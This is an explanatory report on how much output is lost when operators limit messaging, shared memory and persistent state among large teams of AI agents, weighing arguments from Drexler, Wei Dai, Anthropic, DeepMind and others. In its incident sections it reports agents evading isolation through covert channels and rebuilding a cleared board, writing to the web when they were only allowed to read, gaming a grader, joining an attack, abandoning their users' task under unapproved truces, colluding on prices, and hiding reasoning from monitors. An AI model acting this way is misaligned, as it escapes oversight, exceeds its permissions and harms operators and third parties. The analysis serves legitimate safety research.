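# What It Costs to Limit Communication and Memory Among Large Numbers of AI Agents

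## What AI agents share, and how the cost of limiting it is measured

An AI agent is a running copy of a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It has its own tools, such as a code editor, and its own context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Software is easy to copy, so an organisation can run hundreds or thousands of agents in parallel on related work. Such a group is an AI workforce. Its members usually share messages, a common store of files, or notes kept from one task to the next. A developer who worries that agents will coordinate in ways nobody asked for could limit this sharing, but the agents would probably get less done. No study has measured this loss for a whole AI workforce.

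Some of the largest public examples of AI agents working together come from software. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. They wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. A Cursor engineer told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller team of 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler came to 100,000 lines and cost $20,000.

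In a job between those two in size, a company might have 1,000 agents build a browser. Some would write the code that fetches pages, some the layout engine that places each paragraph and picture, and others the tests.

The company might restrict what these agents share because agents that cannot pool information find it harder to act together against their operators' wishes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "AI collusion" and warn that it could defeat safety methods that depend on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one model check another. They mention constraining communication as one response, but note that models can hide messages inside innocent-looking text. In a case from July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files,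 according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then deliberately slowed its research to improve security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*.

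### What an operator can limit

A message channel is any permitted route by which one agent sends information to another while both work. Suppose the agent in charge of the layout engine renames a function that 40 other agents rely on. With a channel, it tells them. Without one, each of the 40 finds out when its own code stops working, and each spends tokens on the same diagnosis. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and they serve as a common measure of compute.)

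Organising the agents' work differently can avoid at least part of this loss. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes the design that Cursor settled on, in which workers exchange no messages with one another. A planner creates tasks. Each worker takes one, works on its own copy of the code and writes a single handoff at the end, which the system delivers to the planner. This arrangement peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. In an earlier attempt, agents worked on pieces of a plan in parallel but could neither communicate nor give feedback on the project as a whole, and Lin thought the results were little better than a single agent's. But Cursor also changed models and redesigned the planning between the two attempts, so comparing them does not show what the handoffs contributed.

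Shared memory is a store that several agents can read and write, such as a forum, a library of results or a code repository. On the browser job, the shared memory is mainly the repository. Without it, the company gets 1,000 fragments of a browser that somebody has to assemble, many of which will solve the same problem separately. For software, removing shared memory looks more damaging than removing anything else.

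A shared store can also reduce output. Cursor's first multi-agent design gave all agents equal roles and one file in which to claim tasks, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three. A rule against that file would have raised output, so the cost of a limit can be negative.

A shared store also spreads bad ideas as readily as good ones. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of 71 mathematics problems, along with a bulletin board, private messages and a library that held every successful solution. Clark recounts in *Import AI 472* that one agent discovered how to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the 34 problems still open. Clark thinks agents tend to improvise channels when they lack them and that people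 can at least monitor the ones they provide, so he does not conclude that developers should close such channels.

Persistent state is information an agent keeps after a task or session ends and can use in the next. If an agent works out on Monday that one of the browser's tests fails at random, and the company wipes its notes overnight, some agent will have to work that out again on Tuesday. Carlini's project ran to nearly 2,000 sessions, about 125 for each of the 16 agents, so there were many points at which information could be lost. Old notes can also do harm. Cursor had its agents rewrite their scratchpads instead of adding to them, and Lin reported that long runs still needed periodic fresh starts because agents drifted.

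Finally, an operator can leave a channel open but restrict its bandwidth, the amount of information it carries per message or per unit of time. Handoffs in Cursor's system describe the work and include concerns, findings and departures from the plan. If the company capped each handoff at 20 words, the planner would still learn that the font code was finished. It might not learn that the worker had guessed at an ambiguous part of the specification on which 30 later tasks depend. Some such loss comes with any division of labour. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "coordination tax" that arises because agents lose detail when they compress their picture of the whole job into messages.

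These limits overlap in practice. Agents that can't message each other but still share a repository can leave each other comments in the code. An experiment that blocks only messages may therefore show little harm, because the agents shared the information another way.

### Measuring the loss

Usefulness cost is the share of output lost, or the extra compute or time needed, when an operator imposes a limit and holds all else equal. The first version is simple to write down:

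output lost = 1 − (restricted output / unrestricted output)

Both outputs have to come from a matched budget, meaning that both arrangements may spend the same number of tokens or the same compute.

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 agents finish 400 tasks in ten days when they can communicate and share a repository. With the same compute, they finish 300 when the company cuts off both. The output lost is 1 − 300/400, or 25%. If the restricted agents need 1.5 times the original compute to finish 400 tasks, the compute multiplier is 1.5. The added time depends on how the company supplies the extra compute. With only 1,000 agents, the job takes fifteen days. It still takes ten if the company can run 1,500 agents from the start and output per agent stays the same.

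So "25% less output" and "50% more compute" can describe the same limit, and it matters which one somebody quotes. Neither figure can be calculated from the other alone. If the restricted agents had kept up their early pace, they would have needed only 1.33 times the compute. In the example, the last 100 tasks went more slowly than the first 300, which is what would happen if those last tasks depended on something another agent knew. In the extreme case, a necessary fact is in one agent's context and the others have no way to discover it, so there is no multiplier because they would fail however much compute they used.

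The answer also depends on what counts as output. Cursor got more commits per hour when it stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct and accepted a small, steady error rate, leaving the errors to be fixed in a later pass. A limit on communication might reduce both commits and errors. It would then lower output as measured in commits, but perhaps not as measured in working features.

Matching budgets is harder than it sounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing multi-agent systems fairly, separates six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Two arrangements can rarely match on all six, so a study has to declare which ones it matched. Messages use up tokens too, because every recipient must read them. Suppose K agents answer a question over T rounds, and from the second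 round on each reads the others' latest answers. The number of independent attempts that would cost the same number of tokens is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of one attempt's tokens that goes on writing the answer, as opposed to reading the question. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, this gives 20. On a matched token budget, then, the fair opponent for five debating agents is 20 independent attempts.

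### The baseline error

Many evaluations compare a group of communicating agents with a single agent and credit the difference to teamwork, but some of that difference may come from having more agents rather than from communication between them.

In the browser example, suppose one agent working alone would have finished one task in the ten days, and 1,000 communicating agents would have finished 400. Suppose also that 1,000 independent agents, which work in parallel with no message channel and no shared memory, would have finished 300 on the same budget. Sharing would then account for the increase from 300 to 400 tasks, and the rest of the gain would come from having 1,000 agents.

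Real results show the same confusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed figures that Choi and colleagues had published for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run of the model averaged 67.0% correct. Five copies that read each other's answers and revised their own averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points from debate. When five copies never communicated and their most common answer was used, the average was 74.7%. Extra attempts explain the whole gain, and debate lowered accuracy by about three points compared with voting alone.

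The vote also took less computation, since it used only the answers that the debaters gave before debating. This strengthens the result, because a baseline that wins with less computation is enough to rule out a benefit from debate. Showing a benefit would require debate to beat a baseline that used at least as much computation.

Five of the published studies in that audit compared a multi-agent system with both a single run and several independent attempts. The multi-agent system beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat several independent attempts. Only 15 of those 53 leads over a single run were distinguishable from statistical noise. The author chose the studies by hand, and most of the nine in the full audit started from a sceptical position, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often communication fails to help. The results do show that beating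 a single run is weak evidence that communication helps.

Equalising the budget fixes only part of this. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and several multi-agent arrangements the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require chaining several facts together. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent had the best score or was statistically tied for it. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a message derived from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does. An agent that has the full text and uses it perfectly therefore gains no information from another agent's summary. On the browser job, however, no agent has the full text. A comparison with one agent also doesn't settle the company's choice,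 which is between 1,000 agents that communicate and 1,000 that don't.

Kim and colleagues tested independent agents and groups that communicated through a coordinator, directly with each other, or both ways. They held prompts, tools and compute constant across 260 configurations. Their headline range, from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse, is relative to a single agent rather than to independent agents. The 70.0% loss came from independent agents on a planning task. Those agents exchanged no messages, so communication did not cause the loss.

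How much messages can add depends on what each agent already knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent starts with the same information, messages cannot supply any that is missing, although the extra computation may still help a model reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents with different information, giving five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, separate pieces of evidence along with some in common that pointed to a wrong answer. Copies that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 independent calls that used almost the same number of tokens.

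So in this test extra compute did not make up for the missing messages. The test supports little more than that, because the model shared and used information too badly to reveal how much a good exchange would help. The debaters mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases. Copies that received irrelevant messages from other questions used more tokens but scored 24.8%, and guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. A single call with all the evidence scored 92.5%. By contrast, *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an agent working alone with one that had the full context and with a communicating group, and found that communication helped when the agent's own view lacked useful context.

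Independent agents are also a difficult baseline for software, because they can vote on the answer to a question but cannot combine 1,000 partial browsers by voting. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which agents work separately and one final call reads everything they produced, using as many tokens in total as the communicating group. A whole browser would be far too long for that final call. A realistic test would probably keep the repository and close one channel at a time, comparing runs with the same agents, tasks and token budget. Cursor's accounts of its browser project don't include such a test. They describe a series of redesigns, during which the models also changed.

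## Three views of the cost

Without a test of that kind, people who argue about the cost have to reason from how engineers divide up work, or from what agents did when operators tried to keep them apart. Some conclude that a developer could limit messages and memory and lose almost nothing, because a good design would limit them anyway. Others expect the loss to be large, and to grow as agents get better at working together. A third group would leave the channels open even if closing them lost little, because people can read what passes through them.

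Hardly any of these writers had a large AI workforce in mind, and some wrote before one existed. Their arguments need some adapting to apply here, which weakens some of them.

### The cost is small

Eric Drexler has made the fullest case that designers lose little by limiting agents' communication and memory. He set it out in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, presented it to AI safety researchers online in 2022, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He was answering the claim that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, so people could never rely on one to check another. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control, and that most of the conditions that impede it are ones designers would choose for practical reasons.

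His model is the way organisations already handle large tasks. Some AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. On the browser job, three models might each draft a design for the layout engine, a fourth might look for flaws, and a lead engineer might pick the winner. The agents that write the code need the chosen design, but they don't need to talk to the models that drafted it. No step requires a single system that knows and remembers everything.

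Drexler pairs six conditions that ease collusion with six that impede it, and gives practical reasons for building systems the second way.

| Eases collusion | Impedes collusion | Practical reason to prefer the latter |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several competing systems give better and more reliable answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | The conspiracy fails unless everyone joins | Varied critics catch bad answers, and any one of them could expose a plot |
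| Similar actors with shared histories and objectives | Diverse actors, some with opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Information can flow between any pair | Information flows through limited channels | Components depend on each other less |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | One-off decisions and limited visibility | A fixed model applied to a series of problems gives stable results |
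| Everyone knows all of this | Actors lack shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Training gives each system what its own task needs |

Only some of these conditions restrict what agents share. Limited channels do so directly, one-off decisions by a fixed model leave little room for persistent state, and withholding strategic knowledge partly limits shared memory. Drexler has an engineering reason for each that would hold even if nobody worried about collusion. Cursor arrived at a similar arrangement while trying to increase throughput, although its workers did share a repository.

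The browser workforce would meet few of the other conditions. A thousand agents is a large number, but copies of one model share their training and most of their objectives, and they work for days in full view of each other's changes. A company that wanted the protection Drexler describes would have to vary its models as well as restrict their communication, and he gives no figure for how that would affect output. One reader of the 2022 version bet that a single large model would outperform a combination of smaller ones with diverse training. Drexler accepted that some tasks call for large models, but thought his argument held despite the exception.

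The same reader thought copies would probably collude and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler answered that some constraints work even on copies. They cannot coordinate in ways that require new shared knowledge if their communication is limited, or time their actions together if they have no common clock. An operator can also repeatedly restart a copy from a saved checkpoint and see what it does in different situations. He added that many jobs call for systems that aren't copies, such as a designer and a tester.

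The reader also doubted that anyone could meaningfully constrain communication between models that interact over the internet, and expected developers to put many models there because that is where the economic value is. Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, against people who say that none can. A case in which poor security defeats one of the six conditions does not refute that claim. The reader answered that this standard was somewhat unhelpful, since people choosing which approaches to pursue need to know which are likely to work.

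Drexler's reply supports his claim about safety, but his claim about cost is still open to objection. If most of the value lies in connected models, a design that suits only disconnected ones may sacrifice little on the tasks it covers and be useless for the rest. How much this matters depends on the task. A company building a browser could keep local copies of the web standards and thousands of test pages, and lose little. An agent that buys parts has to communicate with suppliers, so it could not do its job while disconnected.

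#### Clearing all state

A commenter in another online debate went further than Drexler, drawing an analogy with industrial control systems. Engineers originally wired a controller only to the machine it controlled. Critical infrastructure still works in roughly this way. Firewalls let the control-room panel send messages only to local destinations, and simple, slow programs run the machinery because they are reliable. The commenter would treat AI models similarly. The models would exchange information in a rigid format with fixed fields, consult stored copies of internet sources, and communicate during a task only with temporary copies of other models. The operator would clear all state after the task.

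An agent with no long-term memory cannot build up a secret code a few bits at a time. The commenter also thought that such a system could still do almost any practical task, and that it would be more efficient because it was more reliable.

The argument for stateless agents rests mostly on reliability. Its defenders cite tasks where even rare errors are unacceptable, such as checking the design of a bridge, diagnosing a patient or replacing the brake module in a car. Accumulated state is a familiar source of software failure. An engineer can reproduce and repair a fault in an agent that decides only from its instructions and current inputs, but an agent that also consults three weeks of its own notes may answer the same request differently from one day to the next.

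Stateless design also suggests a way to look for hidden content. An operator can take whatever an agent stored at one step, give it to a different model and have that model finish the task. If the second model does much worse, the first may have been using the space for something other than what the format called for. (It may also just have written bad notes.)

But those examples are all jobs with a natural end. A browser takes weeks to build, and wiping the agents every night would do little harm only if somebody first wrote down whatever was worth keeping. The obvious place to write it is the repository, but then the operator has moved the state into shared memory, where every agent can read it, which is probably not what the commenter intended.

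Agents can also move state outside their own notes. William Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation between AI systems. His *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs. They also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Wiping each agent's notes would have left those repositories and accounts in place. The clear-all-state argument therefore depends on its less convenient requirement, the rule against live internet access, and faces the same objection about where the economic value lies.

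### The cost is large and will grow

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports on agents that searched for software vulnerabilities with and without a shared forum. The team predicts that specialisation and coordination "will dominate over uncoordinated brute-force search", but does not claim that they already do.

The forecast draws on the agents with a forum, which built themselves tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Such specialisation seems to need some form of sharing. Suppose one of the browser agents becomes good at laying out Arabic, which runs from right to left. Its skill is much more useful if the other agents can send it their Arabic pages or borrow its tools. Otherwise, each of them has to solve the problem from scratch. A planner could assign specialisms in advance, but only the ones it foresaw. On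 this argument, a limit deprives the workforce of part of its division of labour, as well as any individual facts that fail to get through.

Bug hunting may even understate the benefit of communication. Anderson notes that when a flaw sits in one piece of code, an agent examining that piece can find it alone. A real attack often has to chain several flaws together. Models rarely connect findings from different fields, even when they have the relevant knowledge and can follow the connection when asked about it. A message from one agent might therefore be enough to make another use what it already knows to look for the right thing. This could help even agents with identical information, where Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof rules out any gain in information. Only a test that gives communicating and independent agents the same budget could show whether the independent agents would make the same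 connection by trying more often.

Copies of a model also interfere with each other, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents came online together and 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began checking the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

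Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent such failures, depending on how the operator prompts them and how willing the model is to collaborate. An ordinary scheduler would probably also have prevented this one, without any messages between agents. The queue is good evidence that a workforce of copies needs coordination, but weaker evidence that the agents must provide it themselves.

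#### Why the loss might grow

The simplest argument that the cost will grow is that smarter agents will cooperate better, and so will lose more when an operator separates them. Anthropic's conclusions only partly support this. The team found that agents worked well together when one could treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear response, but struggled when they had to deal with each other as long-lived peers. They also warn that greater intelligence does not produce coordination by itself.

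Deliberate training might increase how much usefulness agents lose when their communication is limited. According to public information, AI companies are training agents to work as subagents, which take assignments from an orchestrating agent. Anderson expects more of this training, in more complex forms, because companies want agents that can handle ever larger tasks and have strong incentives to scale it up. A model trained to work in a team would presumably do worse alone than one that had always worked alone. Measurements on today's models could therefore underestimate the loss for future models, even if general ability had no effect on it.

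A similar argument applies to persistent state. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, an undated essay, argues that agents lacked human-like long-term memory mainly because they weren't ready to direct and use it. It says the systems they would need already existed in limited form and current projects were pursuing all of them, so it expects no breakthrough to be necessary. An overnight wipe loses little of value when an agent makes poor use of its notes, but it would lose much more if three weeks on the browser had made the agent an expert on it.

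#### Wei Dai's argument about competition

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on AI safety for many years, gives a more general reason to expect limits to be expensive. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which other writers were citing by June 2019, starts from the expectation that AI systems will coordinate more cheaply and on a larger scale than people can. One way would be to merge. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. If two AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, they could agree to replace themselves with one AI that maximises a mixture, for instance

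U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects what each could demand in the bargain. Afterwards there is only one agent, so neither side needs a contract or a court to stop the other from cheating.

Some safety measures would rule out merging. A corrigible AI is one that lets people shut it down or change how it works. It seemingly could not merge with an AI that was not corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way, because the merged system could not satisfy both designs. The corrigible AI would then miss a gain available to its rivals. Wei Dai concludes that any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, since that ability is likely to be an important part of competitiveness.

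Wei Dai was writing about AIs with different values, so his argument doesn't directly show that a workforce whose agents cannot communicate will lose to one whose agents can. The 1,000 copies building a browser come from the same training, which plausibly gives them the same values, and one employer has given them parts of the same job. They have little to bargain over. When the agent in charge of the layout engine renames a function, the other 40 agents have no objection to the new name, but they don't know it. We can't use an argument about the difficulty of reaching agreement to estimate how much that missing information matters.

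Agents can also coordinate in other ways when their messages are limited. A planner can assign them tasks that fit together, and the repository can record the new name. In Wei Dai's example, corrigibility is a property of the AI itself, which other AIs can only accept or reject. An operator, by contrast, can open or close a channel for each task.

The broader premise that coordination helps an AI compete still applies to copies, but whether a developer that restricts sharing will fall behind depends on how much sharing adds to output. Wei Dai doesn't estimate this, and an estimate can't be derived from the argument.

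The original argument applies more closely when copies receive conflicting instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs still ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents agreed to a contest over which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

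Identical training did not prevent conflict here, and the agents reached some of their truces by leaving each other notes in the shared files. They could not have done this if the operator had closed every channel. But an operator might not be happy with the outcome, since the agents dropped their instructions under a deal that no person had approved. The dispute also came from a mistake that a competent planner would avoid. Wei Dai's concern seems most relevant to agents dealing with those of other companies, because their aims really do differ and they have no common planner.

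### Keep the channels open and read them

People who favour open channels can accept that communication is both valuable and dangerous. They think closing a channel loses the benefits and does little to reduce the danger, because agents find another route that nobody is watching.

The Google DeepMind researchers behind the experiment with 100 mathematical agents hold a version of this view. tbreak (2026), a technology news site, names Davide Paglieri as lead author, with five colleagues. In a passage that Clark quotes, they recommend "explicit, transparent, and auditable communication primitives", meaning basic communication tools that the platform provides and others can inspect. They argue that such tools let people oversee the agents and let the agents audit one another. Their experiment offers some support for this, since the library through which the cheat spread also let about a quarter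 of the agents notice it and object. The researchers contrast this with recent cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and showed little dissent.

Clark is more tentative, and calls monitored communication tools "perhaps the key" to alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. His suggestion is based partly on a case from mid-June 2026, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had a task that required them to read the web but not to write to it. They found a way to use their reading tools to write on an obscure German wiki, where researchers later found 18,000 posts. The agents had asked each other for answers, pooled their results and shared techniques for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. According to Anderson, during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board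 without realising it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again.

These cases show that a rule against communication can fail, but not how often it does, because nobody reports when isolation works.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of sellers who compete on price. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each pursued its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

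The version with the channel is easier to investigate because it contains a written agreement. The version without it contains only identical prices, and honest competitors with identical costs may also end up charging the same. Closing the channel removed the best evidence but didn't stop the agents from matching prices. They needed hardly any bandwidth to do so, though, because a price is a single number that every seller can see. Hiding a flaw across several parts of a browser would take a more detailed plan, and the experiment doesn't show that agents could agree on one without a channel.

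*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) gives an example of recorded channels. The researchers recorded every program, message and event in the game. They could watch the run on a live dashboard and pause or stop it at any time, though they never had cause to. An extra agent, the Observer, looked for cheating and found none, and neither did the researchers when they read a sample of the logs.

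That team had only four players. One person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 40-hour weeks, to read the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case at a minute each. People would therefore have to read a sample or leave most of the reading to AI monitors, and the value of an open channel would depend on how good the monitors were.

Even complete logs can be hard to understand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning and deliberation in multi-agent systems are spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. A reviewer could understand each agent's actions and still struggle to work out what the whole system had done. Attackers have already exploited this kind of gap. Anderson describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude, Anthropic's model, break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking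 pieces and gave them to separate subagents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. Reading each agent's messages separately would not be enough on the browser job either.

Timing also matters, because a record that people read a week after a failure comes too late to stop it, though it helps them explain it and perhaps prevent the next one. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents reported the cheating through a feedback channel, but nobody was monitoring it in real time, and the agents couldn't remove false proofs from the library. The researchers propose adding penalties and procedures for settling disputes.

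The most serious difficulty is that monitoring may change what agents write. If a company trains its agents on tasks where collusion earns a high reward, and adds a second model to penalise any collusion it detects, the agents have an incentive to collude less visibly. Anderson therefore thinks adding the second model will not solve the problem, and that the pressure to hide collusion might arise even when nobody applies it directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also raises the possibility that oversight could push agents towards secret codes. A company could reduce the risk by not using what its monitors find in training, but it would then have to forgo using its best evidence of bad behaviour to train that behaviour away.

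Open channels also create a safety risk because they make agents better at whatever they are doing, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Reading the agents' posts in that case would have helped only if someone had acted on them in time.

### The questions in dispute

These disagreements come down to a handful of questions, most of which an experiment could at least partly answer.

- **What do messages add for agents that already have a plan and a repository?** Drexler's sparse designs are cheap only if the answer is "not much". Anthropic's forecast implies a benefit that grows.
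- **What does memory add?** One participant in the debate about stateless agents suspected that this was the main crux, and leaned slightly towards thinking that even a huge context window could not replace long-term memory. Wiping agents after each task is cheap only if a short written record can.
- **Is text enough?** The case for open channels assumes that people can read them. Agents might work faster through latent communication, in which they pass each other internal vectors or cached activations instead of text, and then a rule that they must write in plain language would have a usefulness cost too. Anderson adds that training agents to communicate on a tight token budget may make even their text harder to interpret.
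- **How does the loss change with the number of agents?** Independent agents may duplicate more work as their number grows. But if every agent reads a message from every other, ten agents do 90 readings a round and 1,000 agents do 999,000, so free communication gets more expensive as well.
- **Do narrow channels suffice?** Short handoffs in a fixed format might preserve most of the output. They would also leave less room to conspire and give overseers less to read, which should suit Drexler and the advocates of open channels alike.
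- **Does competition permit restraint?** A limit that costs nothing needs no restraint. For any other, a developer has to decide how much output to give up while its rivals may be giving up none.

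## How much messages between agents add

Researchers have tested the value of messages more directly than the other questions. Several teams gave the same kind of task to agents that could exchange messages and agents that couldn't. Depending on the task, the agents without messages lost up to half their output, lost nothing, or did slightly better. Most of the groups had only two to four agents, and few of the comparisons changed only the messages.

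### Searching for software flaws

The largest comparison is the basis for Anthropic's forecast that specialisation and coordination will win out. The team gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The team also ran its usual method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code without hearing from the others.

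With Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The yields were therefore

with the forum: 266 / 27 ≈ 9.9 flaws per million tokens

without it: 21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2 flaws per million tokens

The agents with a forum look about three times as productive as those without one, so removing the forum would reduce their output by 67%.

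But the two groups searched different code. The team told the independent agents to search each project's core directories, while the agents with a forum could search wherever they expected to find flaws most easily. The forum agents found roughly half of their flaws outside the core directories. Inside those directories they found about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable there.

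A yield of 4.9 finds per million tokens is still about 50% higher than 3.2, but the lower rate is based on only 21 finds. If finds occur at random, a run that produced 21 is consistent with an underlying average anywhere from 13 to 32, and 32 finds would have matched the yield of 4.9. But 4.9 is probably too low for the agents with a forum, because it counts all their tokens, including those they spent outside the core.

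Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That overstates what the independent agents added, since they found only nine flaws that the others had missed. The agents with a forum were still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and at that rate they would have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens.

A fairer test would let 45 independent agents search anywhere, with the same reviewing process and 27 million tokens. They might waste effort by searching the same places, and that waste should count as part of the loss caused by isolating them. Without such a test, the result doesn't show whether the forum adds a great deal or very little. Even a fairer test would not measure the value of messages alone, because a forum is also a shared memory.

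### Three agents on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues held more conditions constant. They used six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent and four kinds of group, each with three working agents. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs end to end. In a centralised group, an orchestrator divided the task and combined the results over up to five rounds. In a decentralised group, the agents exchanged findings directly over three rounds of debate. A hybrid group combined features of the centralised and decentralised groups.

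The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. The last column shows how much lower the independent agents scored than the centralised and decentralised groups, as a share of those groups' scores. That column and a few of the scores were calculated from the published averages and percentage changes.

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Output lost without messages |
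|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 | 10–13% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 | 10–16% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 | 35–40% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 | 40–49% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 10–12% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 | None (9–26% gained) |

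Extra agents helped most in financial analysis, where about 70% of the gain came without communication between them. Three independent agents raised the score from 35% to 55%, and adding an orchestrator raised it to 63%.

The loss is largest in Minecraft, but a sensible operator would use a single agent there. Every group did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent, because the steps have to happen in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and the group used tokens on messages that it could have used on the task. Messages still recovered some of what the group lost by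 splitting up the task.

An operator who removes messages can also reorganise the work. A company with 1,000 research questions could give one to each agent, and the "single" column would then be the right comparison. If the operator uses either a single agent or three independent ones, whichever does better on each benchmark, the loss relative to the best communicating group is 13% on financial analysis, 8% on web research and 5% on office work, with no loss on the other three benchmarks. These figures slightly understate the loss, because an operator would have to choose before seeing the results. They also apply only to tasks small enough for one agent to attempt, which excludes building a whole browser.

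Even the losses in the table are probably overestimates. The system joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so it couldn't choose between conflicting answers. The communicating groups had an orchestrator or a debate to do that. Some of the apparent benefit of messages therefore comes from checking the work, which an operator could add at the end without letting the agents communicate.

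The token budgets also seem less equal than the design suggests. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they report an average success rate of 37.0% and 42.4 successes per thousand tokens for independent agents, compared with 47.7% and 23.9 for decentralised ones. Those figures imply that the decentralised groups used about 2.3 times as many tokens. With that many tokens, independent agents might have closed some of the gap in success rates.

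#### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times, which makes independent agents sound much worse than the table does. In a January 2026 summary, they described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It is not a ratio of wrong answers, since a single agent failed 53% of the time on average and independent agents failed 63% of the time, or 1.2 times as often. The researchers calculated one estimate for each arrangement and used it for every benchmark. Once they had taken other features of the arrangements into account, these estimates did not help to predict performance (p = 0.66, where the usual threshold is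 0.05).

They also broke the mistakes down by type. Independent agents left out a relevant fact that had come up earlier at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% for decentralised groups and 8.3% for centralised ones. They contradicted themselves at a rate of 16.8%, compared with 11.5% and 9.1%. Numerical errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3% in both kinds of group. Messages seem to have helped agents most with keeping track of facts, and less with arithmetic.

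#### The 45% threshold

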